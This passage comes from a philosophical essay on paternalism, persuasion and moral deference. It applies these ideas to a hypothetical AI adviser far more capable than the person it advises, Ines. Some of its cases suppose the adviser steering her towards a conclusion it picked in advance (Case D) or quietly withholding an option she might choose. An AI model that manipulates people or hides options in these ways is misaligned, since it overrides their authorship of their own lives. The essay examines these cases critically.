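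His attitude to Case B is harder to work out. Kant calls immaturity self-incurred, and reproaches people for it, only when they have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. Ines goes through every step, so she isn't lazy or timid, but she doesn't have enough understanding. She is therefore immature by Kant's definition, at least about this decision, but his reproach doesn't apply to her. His remedy may not help her either. He thinks that people who try to walk unaided will learn after a few falls, which assumes that they are capable of walking. Ines could learn a fair amount of hydrology in a year or two, but she won't catch up with an adviser that is far better than she is at nearly everything.

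Kant allows some reliance on others. A person may postpone enlightenment for himself, for a limited time, in matters he ought to know about, but he may not renounce it completely. Ines would be postponing it if she accepted the forecast this spring and studied the soil during her first year. Letting the adviser decide what her life is for, with no intention of ever examining the question herself, would be hard to distinguish from renouncing it.

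He also had more hope for a whole public than for individuals on their own, provided that learned people were free to criticise received opinion in print. This suggests that Ines could rely on other people's criticism where she can't criticise an argument herself, roughly as sensible people rely on medicine. But there may be nobody able to criticise the argument if the adviser outclasses everyone, or makes it up for Ines alone and nobody else ever reads it.

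### Self-government without good reasons

Kant's essay suggests that recognising reasons with someone else's help may not be enough for self-government, and Sarah Buss's work suggests that recognising good reasons may not be necessary for it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether everyday manipulation, like total reprogramming on a smaller scale, takes away some of a person's autonomy. In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), Buss denies that it always does. A manipulator typically influences how the options look to the other person, who still deliberates and decides. Buss also doubts that people who value their autonomy would refuse all such influence. Romantic love, for example, often blinds people to facts and leaves them open to manipulation, yet they welcome it.

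Someone might object that a person who decides on the basis of planted impressions governs herself poorly, like a captain steering by a doctored chart. That seems right for serious deception but much less so for the first months of a love affair. Patricia Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships, although it still sets important limits within them.

If Buss is right, the Kantian argument may reach a true conclusion that does little to defend the adviser's influence. Ines would be the author of her new plan, but she might also have been its author if a charming neighbour who stood to profit had manipulated her into it. Even in Case D, her endorsement could count as her own, and anyone troubled by that case would have to look for the problem in her grounds or in how the adviser treats her.

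### Arguments that force a conclusion

Robert Nozick thought there was something objectionable about arguing, even with good arguments. In a passage from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), quoted in Schmidtz's *Robert Nozick* (2002), he notes that children think of arguing as raised voices and anger, an attempt to push someone around verbally. He suspects that philosophical argument is often much like that, because a strong argument makes someone believe a thing whether he wants to or not. The only penalty for rejecting the conclusion is being called "irrational", which is mild, so Nozick jokes that philosophers may need arguments that set up reverberations in the brain and kill anyone who rejects the conclusion.

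The word "coercive" has a looser sense here than in Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), which analysed coercion in terms of threats. People who give arguments do not normally threaten anyone. *Explaining Nozick* (1982), Reason's review of the later book, interprets him as using the word for something broader, which diminishes a person's value even when nobody uses force and the law should not intervene.

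McKenna starts from the ordinary view that an argument does not compel anyone to change their mind, though a good one may make it rational to. But the person giving the argument can add pressure. In McKenna's example, Craig has a chronic condition, and his doctor argues at length for a particular assistive device. The arguments are good, but the doctor does not have the condition and cannot say much about the cost or inconvenience of living with the device. He also decides which treatments Craig can get. McKenna thinks that the doctor infringes Craig's autonomy by pressing these arguments, even if Craig would be rational to accept them. (George Tsai's challenge to rational persuasion starts from the same difficulty of separating the force of reasons from the force of the person giving them.)

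Stevens and Casey say that arguments themselves exert some force on people, because people do not directly choose what to believe. Someone who does not want an operation can run away from the surgeon, but cannot decide to stop believing that it will hurt. Once Ines has understood the argument for the wetland, she cannot directly control its effect on her, while the adviser chose what to say and when. Changing one belief may also change many others.

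Stevens and Casey ask whether people should therefore get permission before arguing. They reject this as a general rule, partly because everything people say to each other, including a request for permission, influences beliefs. They add that arguing comes with "due notice". When someone presents a consideration as a reason, the listener knows he is trying to influence her beliefs and is prompted to look for a flaw, whereas a story can change her mind without that warning.

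They make an exception for "momentous" arguments, which concern a person's identity, worldview or central projects, and which they think one should ask permission to present. An argument against spending ten years on composing surely qualifies. Ines did bring up her plan, but inviting comments on it is not obviously the same as agreeing to hear the case for a different life. If the adviser asked first, she could not complain that the argument was presented without her consent. But it would still be an open question whether the resulting endorsement was her own, because she would have agreed only to hear the argument and could not choose how it affected her.

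Due notice may even backfire in Case B. According to Stevens and Casey, someone who offers an argument implies that the listener should welcome its effect on her unless she can see what is wrong with it. She may therefore both change her mind and endorse the change, which strengthens the new belief. This is harmless in Case A, because Ines would find a flaw if there were one. In Case B she would miss the flaw, yet looking for one and finding none makes her endorse her new plan more firmly.

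### Being compelled by a reason one sees

A natural reply to Nozick is that a proof can, in a sense, compel belief without taking away freedom. A student who works through the proof that there is no largest prime number cannot go on believing that there is one, but she would gain nothing from being able to ignore what she has seen. The compulsion is harmless because it depends on the reason. If the proof had a gap, she would notice and stop being convinced.

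Ines is in the student's position in Case A but not in Case B, where a flawed version of the argument would have convinced her just as much. In Case B, she is convinced because the argument appears sound, and it is up to the adviser whether it actually is.

A defender could say that this asks too much of Ines. A person can see a real tomato even if she couldn't tell it from a good wax one. If the adviser's argument is sound, perhaps Ines sees the reasons in it, and the reply fails only for a hypothetical double who heard the broken version. This objection has some force, because nobody can tell every sound argument from every possible imitation. A standard that required this would also rule out Case A and probably much of mathematics.

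But the defence covers only Ines's response to the reasons she notices, not her step from those reasons to a ten-year plan. The reasons require her to give up composing only if nothing else she cares about outweighs them. She hasn't noticed anything that does, but that isn't the same as seeing that nothing does.

The defence looks even weaker in Case D, because the wax tomato is not a remote possibility. This situation may not be unusual. McKenna calls it a truism that a huge number of disputed questions have good arguments on several incompatible sides.

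The adviser has not coerced Ines, since it has not threatened her and she would be no freer if it had withheld its argument. But it has a power over her conclusions that she cannot monitor, and Nozick's alternative to knockdown argument would not reduce that power. He wanted a kind of philosophy in which author and reader travel together and the reader moves only where he is ready to, though he admitted that he lacked the skill to write it. This approach might be worse coming from a superior adviser, because a knockdown argument at least has premises that Ines can write down and take to an ecologist. If the adviser just suggests a few walks by the wetland, she has no premises for the ecologist to check.

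Nozick later described an influence of roughly this kind. People who estimate someone's height by adjusting from five feet give lower figures than people who start from six feet. He thought that people who approach a topic through another thinker are similarly influenced, even if they end up disagreeing with that thinker. Ines could turn the wetland down, return to her music, and find that she now judges the music by whether it will keep mattering to other people.

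## When giving someone reasons is paternalistic

Paternalism is intervening in another person's choice for that person's good, typically from distrust of her judgment or against her will. Familiar examples bypass the person's reasoning, as when someone hides a friend's cigarettes or a doctor gives an unconscious patient the treatment she turned down. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering people reasons can also be paternalistic. Arguing with the smoker or the patient seems more respectful, and John Stuart Mill, who opposed compelling people for their own good, had no objection to reasoning with them or even entreating them. If Tsai is right, though, Ines's adviser could wrong her just by arguing with her.

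### Peter and Claire

In Tsai's main example, Claire has just been admitted to a few law schools and some philosophy PhD programmes, and she has another month to choose. Her father, Peter, strongly prefers law and doesn't hide it. He thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake, doubts that Claire can consider everything she should, and isn't open to her changing his mind. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, labour-market forecasts and testimonials about how women fare in each profession.

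Peter tells no lies, and his statistics may be excellent. Tsai thinks he acts paternalistically all the same, because he meets three conditions that are together sufficient for it. Galley sets them out roughly as follows:

1. Peter acts from distrust of Claire's capacity to gather and weigh evidence for her own good.
2. He conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. He intrudes on her deliberation, and so prevents the independent engagement with reasons that a self-determined decision requires.

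The month matters to the second and third conditions. By producing the data at once, Peter shows Claire that he doesn't expect her to find it, or to make good use of it if she does. He also steps in before she has looked into the question herself. She might have spent a week reading about legal careers and another talking to graduate students, and only then asked her father what he thought. Now she can hardly think about salaries without thinking about what he wants her to conclude from them. Tsai thinks she doesn't fully author a decision she reaches this way, whichever programme she picks. Mitchell and Douglas, who take up this part of his argument, compare it to teaching. A teacher with an opinion about a philosophical idea does well to withhold it at first, so that students can consider the idea for themselves.

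Unlike Claire, Ines already has a plan when the conversation starts, so her adviser may be too late rather than too early. Mitchell and Douglas think that late advice can be more disrespectful than early advice. In their example, Bertha has just discovered that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has a strong opinion and good reasons for it. If Alice gives her reasons straight away, she implies that Bertha can't be trusted to work the matter out. If Alice waits until Bertha has made up her mind and told her partner, she implies that Bertha has got it wrong, and may leave Bertha doubting her ability to decide anything important.

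Mitchell and Douglas say Alice lacks the standing to persuade, meaning it isn't her place to do it, however good her reasons are. Standing depends on the relationship as well as the timing. A close friend could say the same things to Bertha, because the friend is likely to know what Bertha values and to have her interests at heart.

Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* gives a reason to doubt that an AI adviser has enough standing with Ines just because it knows her values, even if it might know them better than any of her friends do. Someone who swaps the cardigan in a spouse's suitcase for a blazer before a job interview may be doing nothing objectionable, but it would be very odd for a neighbour to do this. Tsai attributes the difference to shared history, joint projects and mutual vulnerability. He rejects the suggestion that it is only because spouses know more, which would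 allow a stranger with the same information to make the swap. Ines's adviser has at most a shared history with her. It knows her fears about her talent, but it has none of its own to confide in return.

### What is wrong with it

Tsai objects to paternalism between individuals because it insults the other person by showing distrust and takes over something she was entitled to do herself. Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees that giving reasons can be objectionably paternalistic, but thinks such persuasion is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will. Davis reads Tsai as objecting instead that it undermines the value of the person's life.

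These accounts lead to different conclusions if the story changes a little. Suppose Claire comes home and begs her father to tell her everything he knows about legal careers. His data would crowd out her own inquiry as much as before, but he would be doing what she wanted. Or suppose she has told him to stay out of it, and on the last evening he gently mentions a single statistic. He barely interferes with her deliberation, but he still acts against her will. He seems to wrong her slightly in the second version and not in the first, even though she loses more in the first. If so, Davis's account better explains how Claire is wronged, while Tsai's better explains what she stands to lose.

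Seana Shiffrin's account, from 2000, predates Tsai's and has influenced most of this literature. For her, the paternalist substitutes her own judgment for someone else's on a matter that is properly his to control, whether or not it concerns his welfare. In one of her examples, which Galley quotes, a man asks a question after a talk, and an excited colleague interrupts to put his point better. She may have a better command of the point than he does, but the question was his to ask. Ines's adviser does something similar in the first premise of its argument, when it tells her what she most wants from these ten years. Even if that is exactly what she was struggling to say, it would have been better to let her finish.

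Shiffrin doesn't regard ordinary persuasion as paternalistic, however. If a woman refuses to help a man with his carpentry because she thinks he relies on other people too much, her refusal is paternalistic. If she instead tells him so and persuades him to do the work himself, she isn't being paternalistic, because she has left the matter to his judgment. This exemption fits Case A well. In Case D, the adviser selected the wetland, and Ines would have accepted whichever conclusion the adviser chose to defend, so her own judgment had very little influence on the choice. Shiffrin's reason for exempting persuasion therefore seems not to apply there, even though the adviser only uses persuasion.

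Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, develops Shiffrin's idea and accepts Tsai's point that people can give reasons in the wrong manner or at the wrong moment, for example by inundating someone with relevant reasons while subtly pressing him to decide quickly. He also ranks how objectionable paternalistic acts are by which of three powers they interfere with. Recognition is the power to see an option as worth considering, discrimination is the power to choose among such options, and satisfaction is the power to carry out what one has chosen. Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who deceives her adult son to stop him drinking. She could try to keep him ignorant of alcohol and its attractions, exaggerate its dangers, or conceal a friend's invitation to the bar. Cholbi considers the first the most objectionable as paternalism, because it determines which options the son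 has to choose from, and the last the least, because it doesn't interfere with his aims.

On this ranking, an adviser that organised Ines's composing schedule behind her back would do fairly little wrong. One that kept quiet about the dried-out wetlands to protect her from overreacting would interfere with how she weighs her options. The gravest interference might be the hardest for her to notice. Suppose the adviser also thought of a third option, teaching music in the local school, but didn't mention it because it expected her to choose it and regret it. Ines would then hear only good reasons for the wetland and would never know that the adviser had withheld an option.

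Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, is less willing to blame persuasion. He argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, roughly meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge or understanding. He also replies that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Peter's closed mind does look like a shortcoming. But if the statistics convince Claire, Peter meets all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion, since none of them requires the persuader to listen. Bondy's reply therefore works only for a more demanding notion of persuasion. It may show that the ideal isn't at fault, but Claire still has just as much to complain about. Peter also seems to care about her knowledge of the legal job market mainly as a way of getting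 her into it, so "epistemically paternalistic" describes him only loosely.

### Declining to argue

An adviser might not avoid paternalism by keeping its opinion to itself. Galley thinks that silence can be paternalistic too, as in his example of a professor who says nothing to a waitress about vaccines. On his account, silence is paternalistic when someone doesn't try to persuade another person because he distrusts her capacity to engage with his reasons and assumes that he is the better judge of her competence. He builds on Shiffrin's carpentry example, in which the paternalist also does nothing.

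Galley distinguishes distrusting a person's will from distrusting their judgment. When a family confronts an alcoholic relative about his drinking, they doubt that he will look after himself but expect him to see the point once they have made it. If they call off the intervention because they think he could never understand, they distrust his judgment as well. Galley thinks persuaders should assume that the other person has made a mistake, such as relying on bad sources, not that the person is incapable of getting the matter right.

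Galley also replies to Tsai that each of his three conditions comes in degrees, and that Tsai's example is near the bad end of all of them. Any attempt to persuade involves some distrust, since nobody tries to change the mind of a person whose judgment on the matter he trusts completely. Peter would be much less objectionable if he merely thought that Claire might have missed an article, and said so with some humility. Even his intervention in her deliberation might be permissible if he were willing to be persuaded in return. Galley thinks that Peter's unwillingness to be persuaded is a significant part of what is wrong with him, and that it has nothing to do with giving reasons as such.

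The point about degrees seems right, but it is a weaker objection to Tsai than Galley suggests. Tsai can agree that milder versions are harmless, since he already thinks that hedging and acknowledging whose decision it is can make persuasion permissible. And Peter's refusal to listen doesn't explain why the month matters. An open-minded Peter who brought the same data on the same evening would still have presented it before the person he was advising had a chance to think the decision through alone.

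In Ines's case, the two worries are compatible. Her adviser could tell her that it has doubts about the ten-year plan and ask whether she would like to hear them now, later or not at all. This would probably satisfy Tsai, because Ines could think first, and also Galley, because waiting is different from giving up on her.

### When the low opinion is accurate

Peter may be wrong about his daughter, but Ines's adviser is right that it judges these matters far better than she does and that she is more likely to choose badly on her own. If the insult lies in underrating someone, the adviser may not be insulting her. Tsai asks in a note whether distrust undervalues a person's agency when she really is likely to choose imprudently, and leaves the question open. His other complaint doesn't depend on the answer. An adviser that gives Ines reasons before she has thought the matter through deprives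 her of the chance to do that thinking herself, even if she would have done it poorly.

Cholbi argues that any power of judgment can go wrong, so we can't respect people's judgment only when they use it well. He borrows the idea of "opacity respect" from the political philosopher Ian Carter. On this view, once someone has a certain minimum of rational capacity, others should not let their estimates of how much more she has guide how they treat her. Cholbi compares this to a judge who sets aside hearsay. The judge need not pretend that the evidence doesn't exist, but he may not use it.

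Ines is well above any such minimum. It matters that the minimum doesn't rise with the adviser's abilities, because otherwise an AI could release itself from having to respect people just by becoming more capable. But opacity respect fits advice awkwardly, because an adviser has to notice that Ines knows little about soil in order to explain it to her. A rule that forbade this would forbid teaching. Perhaps the adviser may use its estimate of her abilities to help her understand but not to decide on her behalf. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply in Case B, where deciding which considerations she can cope with largely determines what she will conclude.

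In *Identity Threat*, a post from the London School of Economics, Tina thinks she is the better judge of where Ursula should study and steers her choice. Ursula may concede that Tina is her "educational superior", but probably not that Tina is her moral superior, with a right to guide decisions that mainly concern Ursula. Shiffrin's interrupted questioner could say much the same. For Davis and for Mitchell and Douglas, too, the adviser's accuracy doesn't remove the wrong, because advisers can be completely right about someone and still act against her will or when it isn't their place.

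Galley's account is more favorable to the adviser. He says that paternalistic distrust is excessive and unwarranted, and he distinguishes it from recognizing that everyone has limited time and attention and must depend on others for much of what they know. Distrusting Ines's hydrology is neither. Galley would not object to the adviser's low opinion of it, but he would still want the adviser to support her thinking and not replace it. Bondy's category also favors the adviser, since the more Ines has to learn, the larger the epistemic benefit that could justify interfering with her inquiry.

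A very large gap also undermines the claim that persuading someone shows trust in her. According to Cholbi, offering reasons expresses at least minimal confidence in the other person and gives her a chance to show that she can judge well. He adds in a note that a person might also choose persuasion merely because it is convenient. Peter can't be sure how Claire will respond to his data, so he relies on her to some extent. An adviser that can predict Ines's response to each argument hardly relies on her at all. In Case B it may be confident that she will reach the right conclusion, but mostly because it is confident in its own argument. In Case D it could be just as confident of leading her to the wrong one. Giving her arguments may still be the most respectful thing the adviser can do, but it is weak evidence that the adviser respects her.

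So its superiority excuses the adviser's opinion of Ines, and perhaps some frankness about it. It doesn't excuse taking over the decision.

### Advice she asked for

Most of the wrongs described so far do not arise when a person has asked for advice. Cholbi holds that if a person's consent is minimally rational, her own judgment authorises what the other person does, so he is not substituting his judgment for hers. Advice that Ines asks for is not against her will, and Mitchell and Douglas think the right time to give advice is after someone has asked for it. If Claire had asked Peter for advice, much of the case against him would disappear.

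Ines only raised her plan, but even someone who clearly invites argument may be agreeing to less than it seems. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, imagines a man who believes the Moon landing was a hoax and sits at a public booth under a sign challenging people to change his mind. A skilled persuader argues him out of his whole view of the world, ignoring signs that this is devastating him. Marshall thinks the persuader could still be insensitive, because the man agreed to an argument without realising that he might lose something his life depended on, such as his place in a community.

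Marshall writes about political beliefs, particularly those that people maintain largely for personal reasons and also regard as proof that they reason well. He says some other beliefs are similar. Ines's belief that her music deserves ten years could well be one of them, if her friendships and self-image are built around it. Arguing her out of it would be disrespectful unless she gave fully informed and rational consent. With anything less, Marshall thinks, the persuader may be justified on balance and still owe an apology.

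Full information is hard for Ines to get. Before she hears the argument, she can't know how strong it is or what it would do to her, while a superior adviser may have a good idea of both. So besides asking whether she wants to hear a case against composing, as Stevens and Casey's request for permission requires, it could warn her that the case will probably change her mind and that people who give up a vocation often lose friends along with it. She would then have a more accurate idea of what she was consenting to, though she would still be relying on the adviser to tell her how large the risk is.

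Invited advice can also have a cumulative effect over ten years. Tsai observes in his later chapter that help can subtly alter two people's status, because the helper becomes a surrogate for the other person's agency. Friends can accept this because each depends on the other in turn and neither is permanently in charge. The adviser, however, will never need Ines's guidance in return. She might willingly ask each of a thousand questions and still dislike the resulting relationship, which she never agreed to as a whole.

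### Being open to someone with no corrections

Marshall holds that treating people as fellow reasoners requires being open to learning from them, as well as sincerely giving them reasons and pointing out their errors. He cites Kant's instruction not to dismiss another person's mistaken judgment as absurd, but to suppose that it contains some truth and look for it. Galley relies on this idea when he blames Peter for refusing to hear Claire out.

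Claire could easily teach Peter something, for instance about philosophy or about herself, but Ines's adviser has already considered nearly everything she is likely to say. If openness just means being willing to change one's mind when given a good reason, the adviser can be sincerely open without ever changing its mind. Similarly, a mathematics professor can be sincerely open to corrections from first-year students, even if she receives one only every few years. She shows her openness by checking each objection instead of assuming that it must be wrong.

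But the students can usually see that she has checked, and they can also see when she finds their mistake. In Case B, Ines has no such evidence. If she objects that the wetland might flood and the adviser answers, she can't tell whether it took the objection seriously or had its answer ready beforehand. Peter's closed mind would have shown within a few minutes, but an adviser that never needs to concede a point can seem equally gracious whether or not it would concede one.

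Openness matters most where Ines has something to contribute. She won't correct the forecast about soil and water, but she may well correct the claim about what she most wants, and she can say what else she cares about. The adviser might predict her answers, but it should still be slow to overrule them, because sometimes she will only find out what she wants by trying to say it. Kant's instruction suggests doing more than waiting for objections. The adviser could look for what is right in her original plan, for example that ten uninterrupted years with an instrument would be hard to get again, and tell her so even though it weakens the case for the wetland. Finding the correction for her would be generous, but it would leave the adviser in charge of both sides of the argument.

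### What the wrong implies about ownership

Peter can wrong Claire without making her decision any less her own, much as the parents in Christman's example wronged their daughter with the surprise car. Distrust by itself doesn't affect whether a decision is one's own. Suppose Claire had read the same statistics the week before. Peter's presentation would be just as insulting, but it would tell her nothing new, and her decision could be as much her own as if he had never given it. Lack of standing doesn't by itself affect ownership either. A stranger on a train who tells Ines what to do with her life is out of line, but she can think about his argument for a year and make the project hers. Even when someone receives advice against her will, her decision may still be her own, since she may examine the advice later and be glad of it.

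Intruding on a person's deliberation matters more for ownership, because working out for oneself how the reasons bear on one's life is plausibly part of what makes a decision one's own. The LSE post describes a choice that someone else has steered as "less fully her own", and it seems right to treat this as a matter of degree, since Claire does not lose her decision in one evening. She has a month left to set the statistics aside, talk to lawyers who hate their jobs, and return to her father's figures with questions he hadn't thought of.

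In Case A, Ines can recover in the same way from an adviser that spoke too soon or too forcefully. In Case B, a month would give her time to ask what she wants and to write her own list of what matters to compare with the adviser's. That would be useful, but it would not turn Case B into Case A. The adviser's good manners don't guarantee ownership either. In Case D, it could wait for Ines to ask, warn her, hedge and listen, so that nobody could reasonably call it paternalistic, and she would still end up wanting whichever project it had decided to defend.

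## Understanding a reason and taking an adviser's word

Deference means adopting a view because someone else holds it, not because one sees why it is right. Understanding means grasping why a conclusion holds, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. Ines defers in Case C and understands in Case A, but Case B falls between the two. In Case B, she can repeat the argument for the wetland well to friends over dinner. One guest, an engineer, says that the new bypass has lowered the water table and that the place will be a dry field again in fifteen years. Ines cannot tell whether this is a serious objection without asking the adviser.

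Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, breaks the understanding of a moral claim down into six abilities. The list works just as well for a claim about wetlands:

| Ability | A test for Ines in Case B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | The adviser takes her through the argument | Pass |
| Explain the conclusion in her own words | A friend asks why she gave up composing | Pass |
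| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Someone reads her the premises and stops there | Pass |
| Give the reasons for the conclusion | Someone asks what is so good about this wetland | Pass |
| Draw the right conclusion in a similar case | The site is a cut-over peat bog instead of a river meadow | Fail |
| Give the right reasons in a similar case | An ecologist tells her the bog is a poor choice and asks her why | Fail |

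Ines does well with questions close to the conversation she had. She could also handle some changes, such as learning that the composing would take two years instead of ten, because these changes concern her own plans. So she has part of what understanding requires. Hills adds that nobody can understand why something is true if it is false, and that people can think they understand when they do not. Ines therefore can't tell how much she understands by asking whether the argument makes sense to her.

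### Deferring as a use of one's own judgment

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended deference to authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. On this view, an authority provides a service. Raz also held that an authority's directive should replace some of the person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

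Suppose Ines faces a hundred decisions with two options each. The adviser picks the better option 95 times and she picks it 60 times, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 41 times, and the adviser will be right in about 38 of those disagreements. If she always follows the adviser, she gets 95 right. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 78. Overruling the adviser on a hunch therefore makes her worse off, unless she can tell which three disagreements she is right about.

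Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) makes the parallel claim about belief, that an authority's belief is a reason that should replace a person's other reasons on the matter. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with governing oneself, because the person herself conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth this way than by working it out alone. Buchak, in *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority*, likewise argues that it can be rational to defer even when the authority contradicts one's own reasoning. If they are right, Ines still uses her own judgment in Case C to decide whom to trust, and she may be better at judging that than at judging questions of hydrology.

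Zagzebski's second justification is that a belief is more likely to survive the person's own careful reflection if she takes it from the authority. This doesn't help in Case D, because the adviser could equip Ines to go on believing in either the wetland or her music, and either belief would survive her reflection.

Michael Garnett raises a different worry, which Galley discusses, about someone who treats another person's wishes as weighty reasons in themselves, whatever those wishes are. She may have chosen this arrangement freely, but Garnett compares the result to a ghost-written life, with someone else dictating the content. Ines, at least at first, follows the adviser because she thinks it is right about what would be good, and its wishes don't matter to her. After she has gone ten years without finding grounds to disagree, though, an onlooker might struggle to tell her apart from the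 person Garnett describes.

*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) is the best-known defence of deference in ethics. Enoch argues that, other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. Sometimes a person can do this only by following someone with better moral judgment, and then deferring is required. A man who knows that his friend is better at hard moral cases but insists on his own verdict takes an avoidable risk with other people's interests.

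### The case against taking moral views on trust

Even Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference. Hills locates the oddity in accepting a bare verdict, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", without reasons. Nobody objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, or to taking moral advice that one then assesses critically.

Hills's main example, in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), is a man whose seriously ill friend asks for help to die. The man consults a parish priest, whom he rightly admires, and does what the priest tells him. Hills grants that the man may now know what to do. But only the priest has responded to the reasons that make the action right. The man did the right thing because the priest told him to, so his action lacks full moral worth and he falls short of full virtue.

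Hills regards this as a missed ideal and not as a prohibition. Children have to start from moral claims they take on trust, and some adults should do so too. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognising it in subtle cases. When women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. (In an earlier paper, which Sliwa quotes, Hills was sterner, and called it unacceptable for adults who can think about moral questions themselves to refuse to.)

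Howell combines the two sides in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*. Perhaps people who can't easily find out for themselves should nearly always defer, because otherwise they are likely to do something wrong, but it would still have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring. According to Hills's survey, Howell thinks that virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together, and that a verdict taken on trust may be unconnected to the rest of them. Hills answers that the verdict might fit, or might be the first step towards a view that does.

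Sarah McGrath has no doubt that deference can provide moral knowledge. In McGrath (2023), a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, she argues that people absorb much of what they know about right and wrong from those around them, and can know it without being able to justify it. But people who defer to a moral expert typically can't give the reasons that others expect for a moral view. Nor can they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. They also have trouble identifying the expert. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but people judge someone's moral sense mostly by whether it agrees with their own. An adviser whose moral judgment was far better than everyone else's would often disagree with them, and so would look unreliable.

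Other philosophers doubt these explanations. Sliwa thinks some of the standard examples seem odd only because the person in them is ignorant of something morally basic, and that there is nothing wrong with asking someone in order to learn it. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the accounts based on understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy, but still defends a moderate suspicion of moral testimony. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, trace the suspicion to the fact that the other person is usually no better placed to judge than oneself. If that were the whole explanation, a superior adviser would be the right kind to defer to. McGrath's problem would remain, however, because Ines would first have to establish that the adviser was superior on this question.

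### From moral beliefs to a ten-year project

Enoch notes that the unease about deference extends beyond morality, and Covaci (2019) tries to explain it for prudential and aesthetic matters as well. But the arguments do not all apply equally well outside morality.

Enoch's defence is much weaker here. Choosing either the wetland or the music would not be wrong, so Ines doesn't need to minimise a risk of wrongdoing. She might waste ten years, but she is entitled to take that risk with her own life. At most, a prudential version of Enoch's argument would make it sensible for her to defer.

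Raz's defence has an exception that fits her case closely. In later work he added that an authority is legitimate only on matters where getting things right is more important than deciding for oneself. Filing a tax return is such a matter, but choosing a vocation probably isn't, or at least not entirely, since much of a vocation's value comes from having chosen it. Someone could fairly reply that ten years is too long to spend on a mistake merely because it was one's own. I doubt there is a general rule for how much worse a self-chosen decade can be before the exception stops applying.

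Hills's point about moral worth only partly carries over, because a person can make a wetland restoration project her own without having morally admirable reasons for it. Hills's list of abilities matters more. A moral verdict can settle a matter quickly, but a project involves thousands of further decisions, such as whether to flood the lower field in a dry year, and each is a new case. In Case C Ines would have to ask the adviser every time, and in Case B nearly as often. Howell's worry also carries over, since a person who has only been told that a project is worthwhile may not have the feelings that would motivate her to go out and work the sluices in February.

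McGrath's demand for reasons hardly applies to personal choices. People owe others an explanation when they call something wrong, but "I've always wanted to" is a good explanation for taking up composing. Her difficulty about identifying experts gets worse, though, because nobody can live the same ten years again to compare choices, so there is no record of which advisers were right.

Hills also considers an argument that she rejects for morality. If moral truths depended on each individual's attitudes, there would be little point in trusting anyone else's moral judgment, but this view would imply an extreme relativism. A similar view about life projects is much easier to accept. What would be a good decade for Ines plausibly does depend on her attitudes, and this gives her some authority that she lacks about sales taxes or euthanasia. She can still be wrong, and the adviser might understand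 her attitudes better than she does.

Her reliance on the adviser for facts is less troubling. In another of Hills's examples, someone reads in a mostly inaccurate textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths, and rightly concludes that he was evil. The reader was lucky that this page was correct, so he doesn't know that Pol Pot was evil, but he can understand why. Similarly, Ines could take the forecast about soil on trust and still understand why, given that forecast, the wetland suits her better than the music. But she would lose this understanding if she also took on trust the judgment that nothing else she cares about outweighs it.

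### Price's worry about persuasion, and Galley's reply

So far the choice has been between hearing reasons and taking someone's word. Price (2020), in *Leadership and the Ethics of Influence*, complicates that contrast. He asks whether influence bypasses a person's agency and who is ultimately in control. Galley reports that Price thinks rational persuasion can fail on the question of control. A persuader wants the other person to accept his view, not just consider his reasons, and he may get her to defer to his judgment by arguing for it.

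Galley accepts that this would be serious for what he calls identity-constituting beliefs, which are about matters that shape who a person is, such as morality, family and career. It is fine to defer to a botanist about how plants respond to heavy metals, or to a petrol station attendant about the way back to the main road. It seems less fine for Jillian, a student whose only reason for believing that she should go to medical school is that her father believes it. Jillian has what Enoch and McGrath call opaque evidence, which indicates that something is true without indicating why. (A student has opaque evidence for a theorem if she believes it because she has to prove it in an exam. The proof itself would be transparent evidence.) Jillian cannot reflect on reasons she doesn't have, so Galley thinks she fails to author an important part of her life. He notes that Daniela Dover describes the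 view that influence over such beliefs deserves "heightened scrutiny", but ends up rejecting it.

Galley's reply to Price uses two versions of a story about a mother, Agnes, who wants her daughter Olivia to become a vegan. In the first, a case of blunt deference, Agnes gives Olivia a lot of evidence about animal suffering and the environment. She doubts that Olivia will see why it supports giving up animal products completely rather than just eating fewer of them, but she doesn't mind as long as Olivia agrees. In the second, which Galley calls subtle deference, Agnes does want Olivia to see why and is happy to help her, but won't listen to objections.

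Galley counts only the second version as persuasion, because a persuader by definition expects the other person to appreciate how the reasons support the conclusion. That version is still flawed by its "authoritative air", since Agnes treats her daughter as someone who can receive reasons but has none worth hearing. This is disrespectful, but it doesn't stop Olivia from thinking for herself. If she defers anyway, she does so inadvertently, and persuasion is not to blame.

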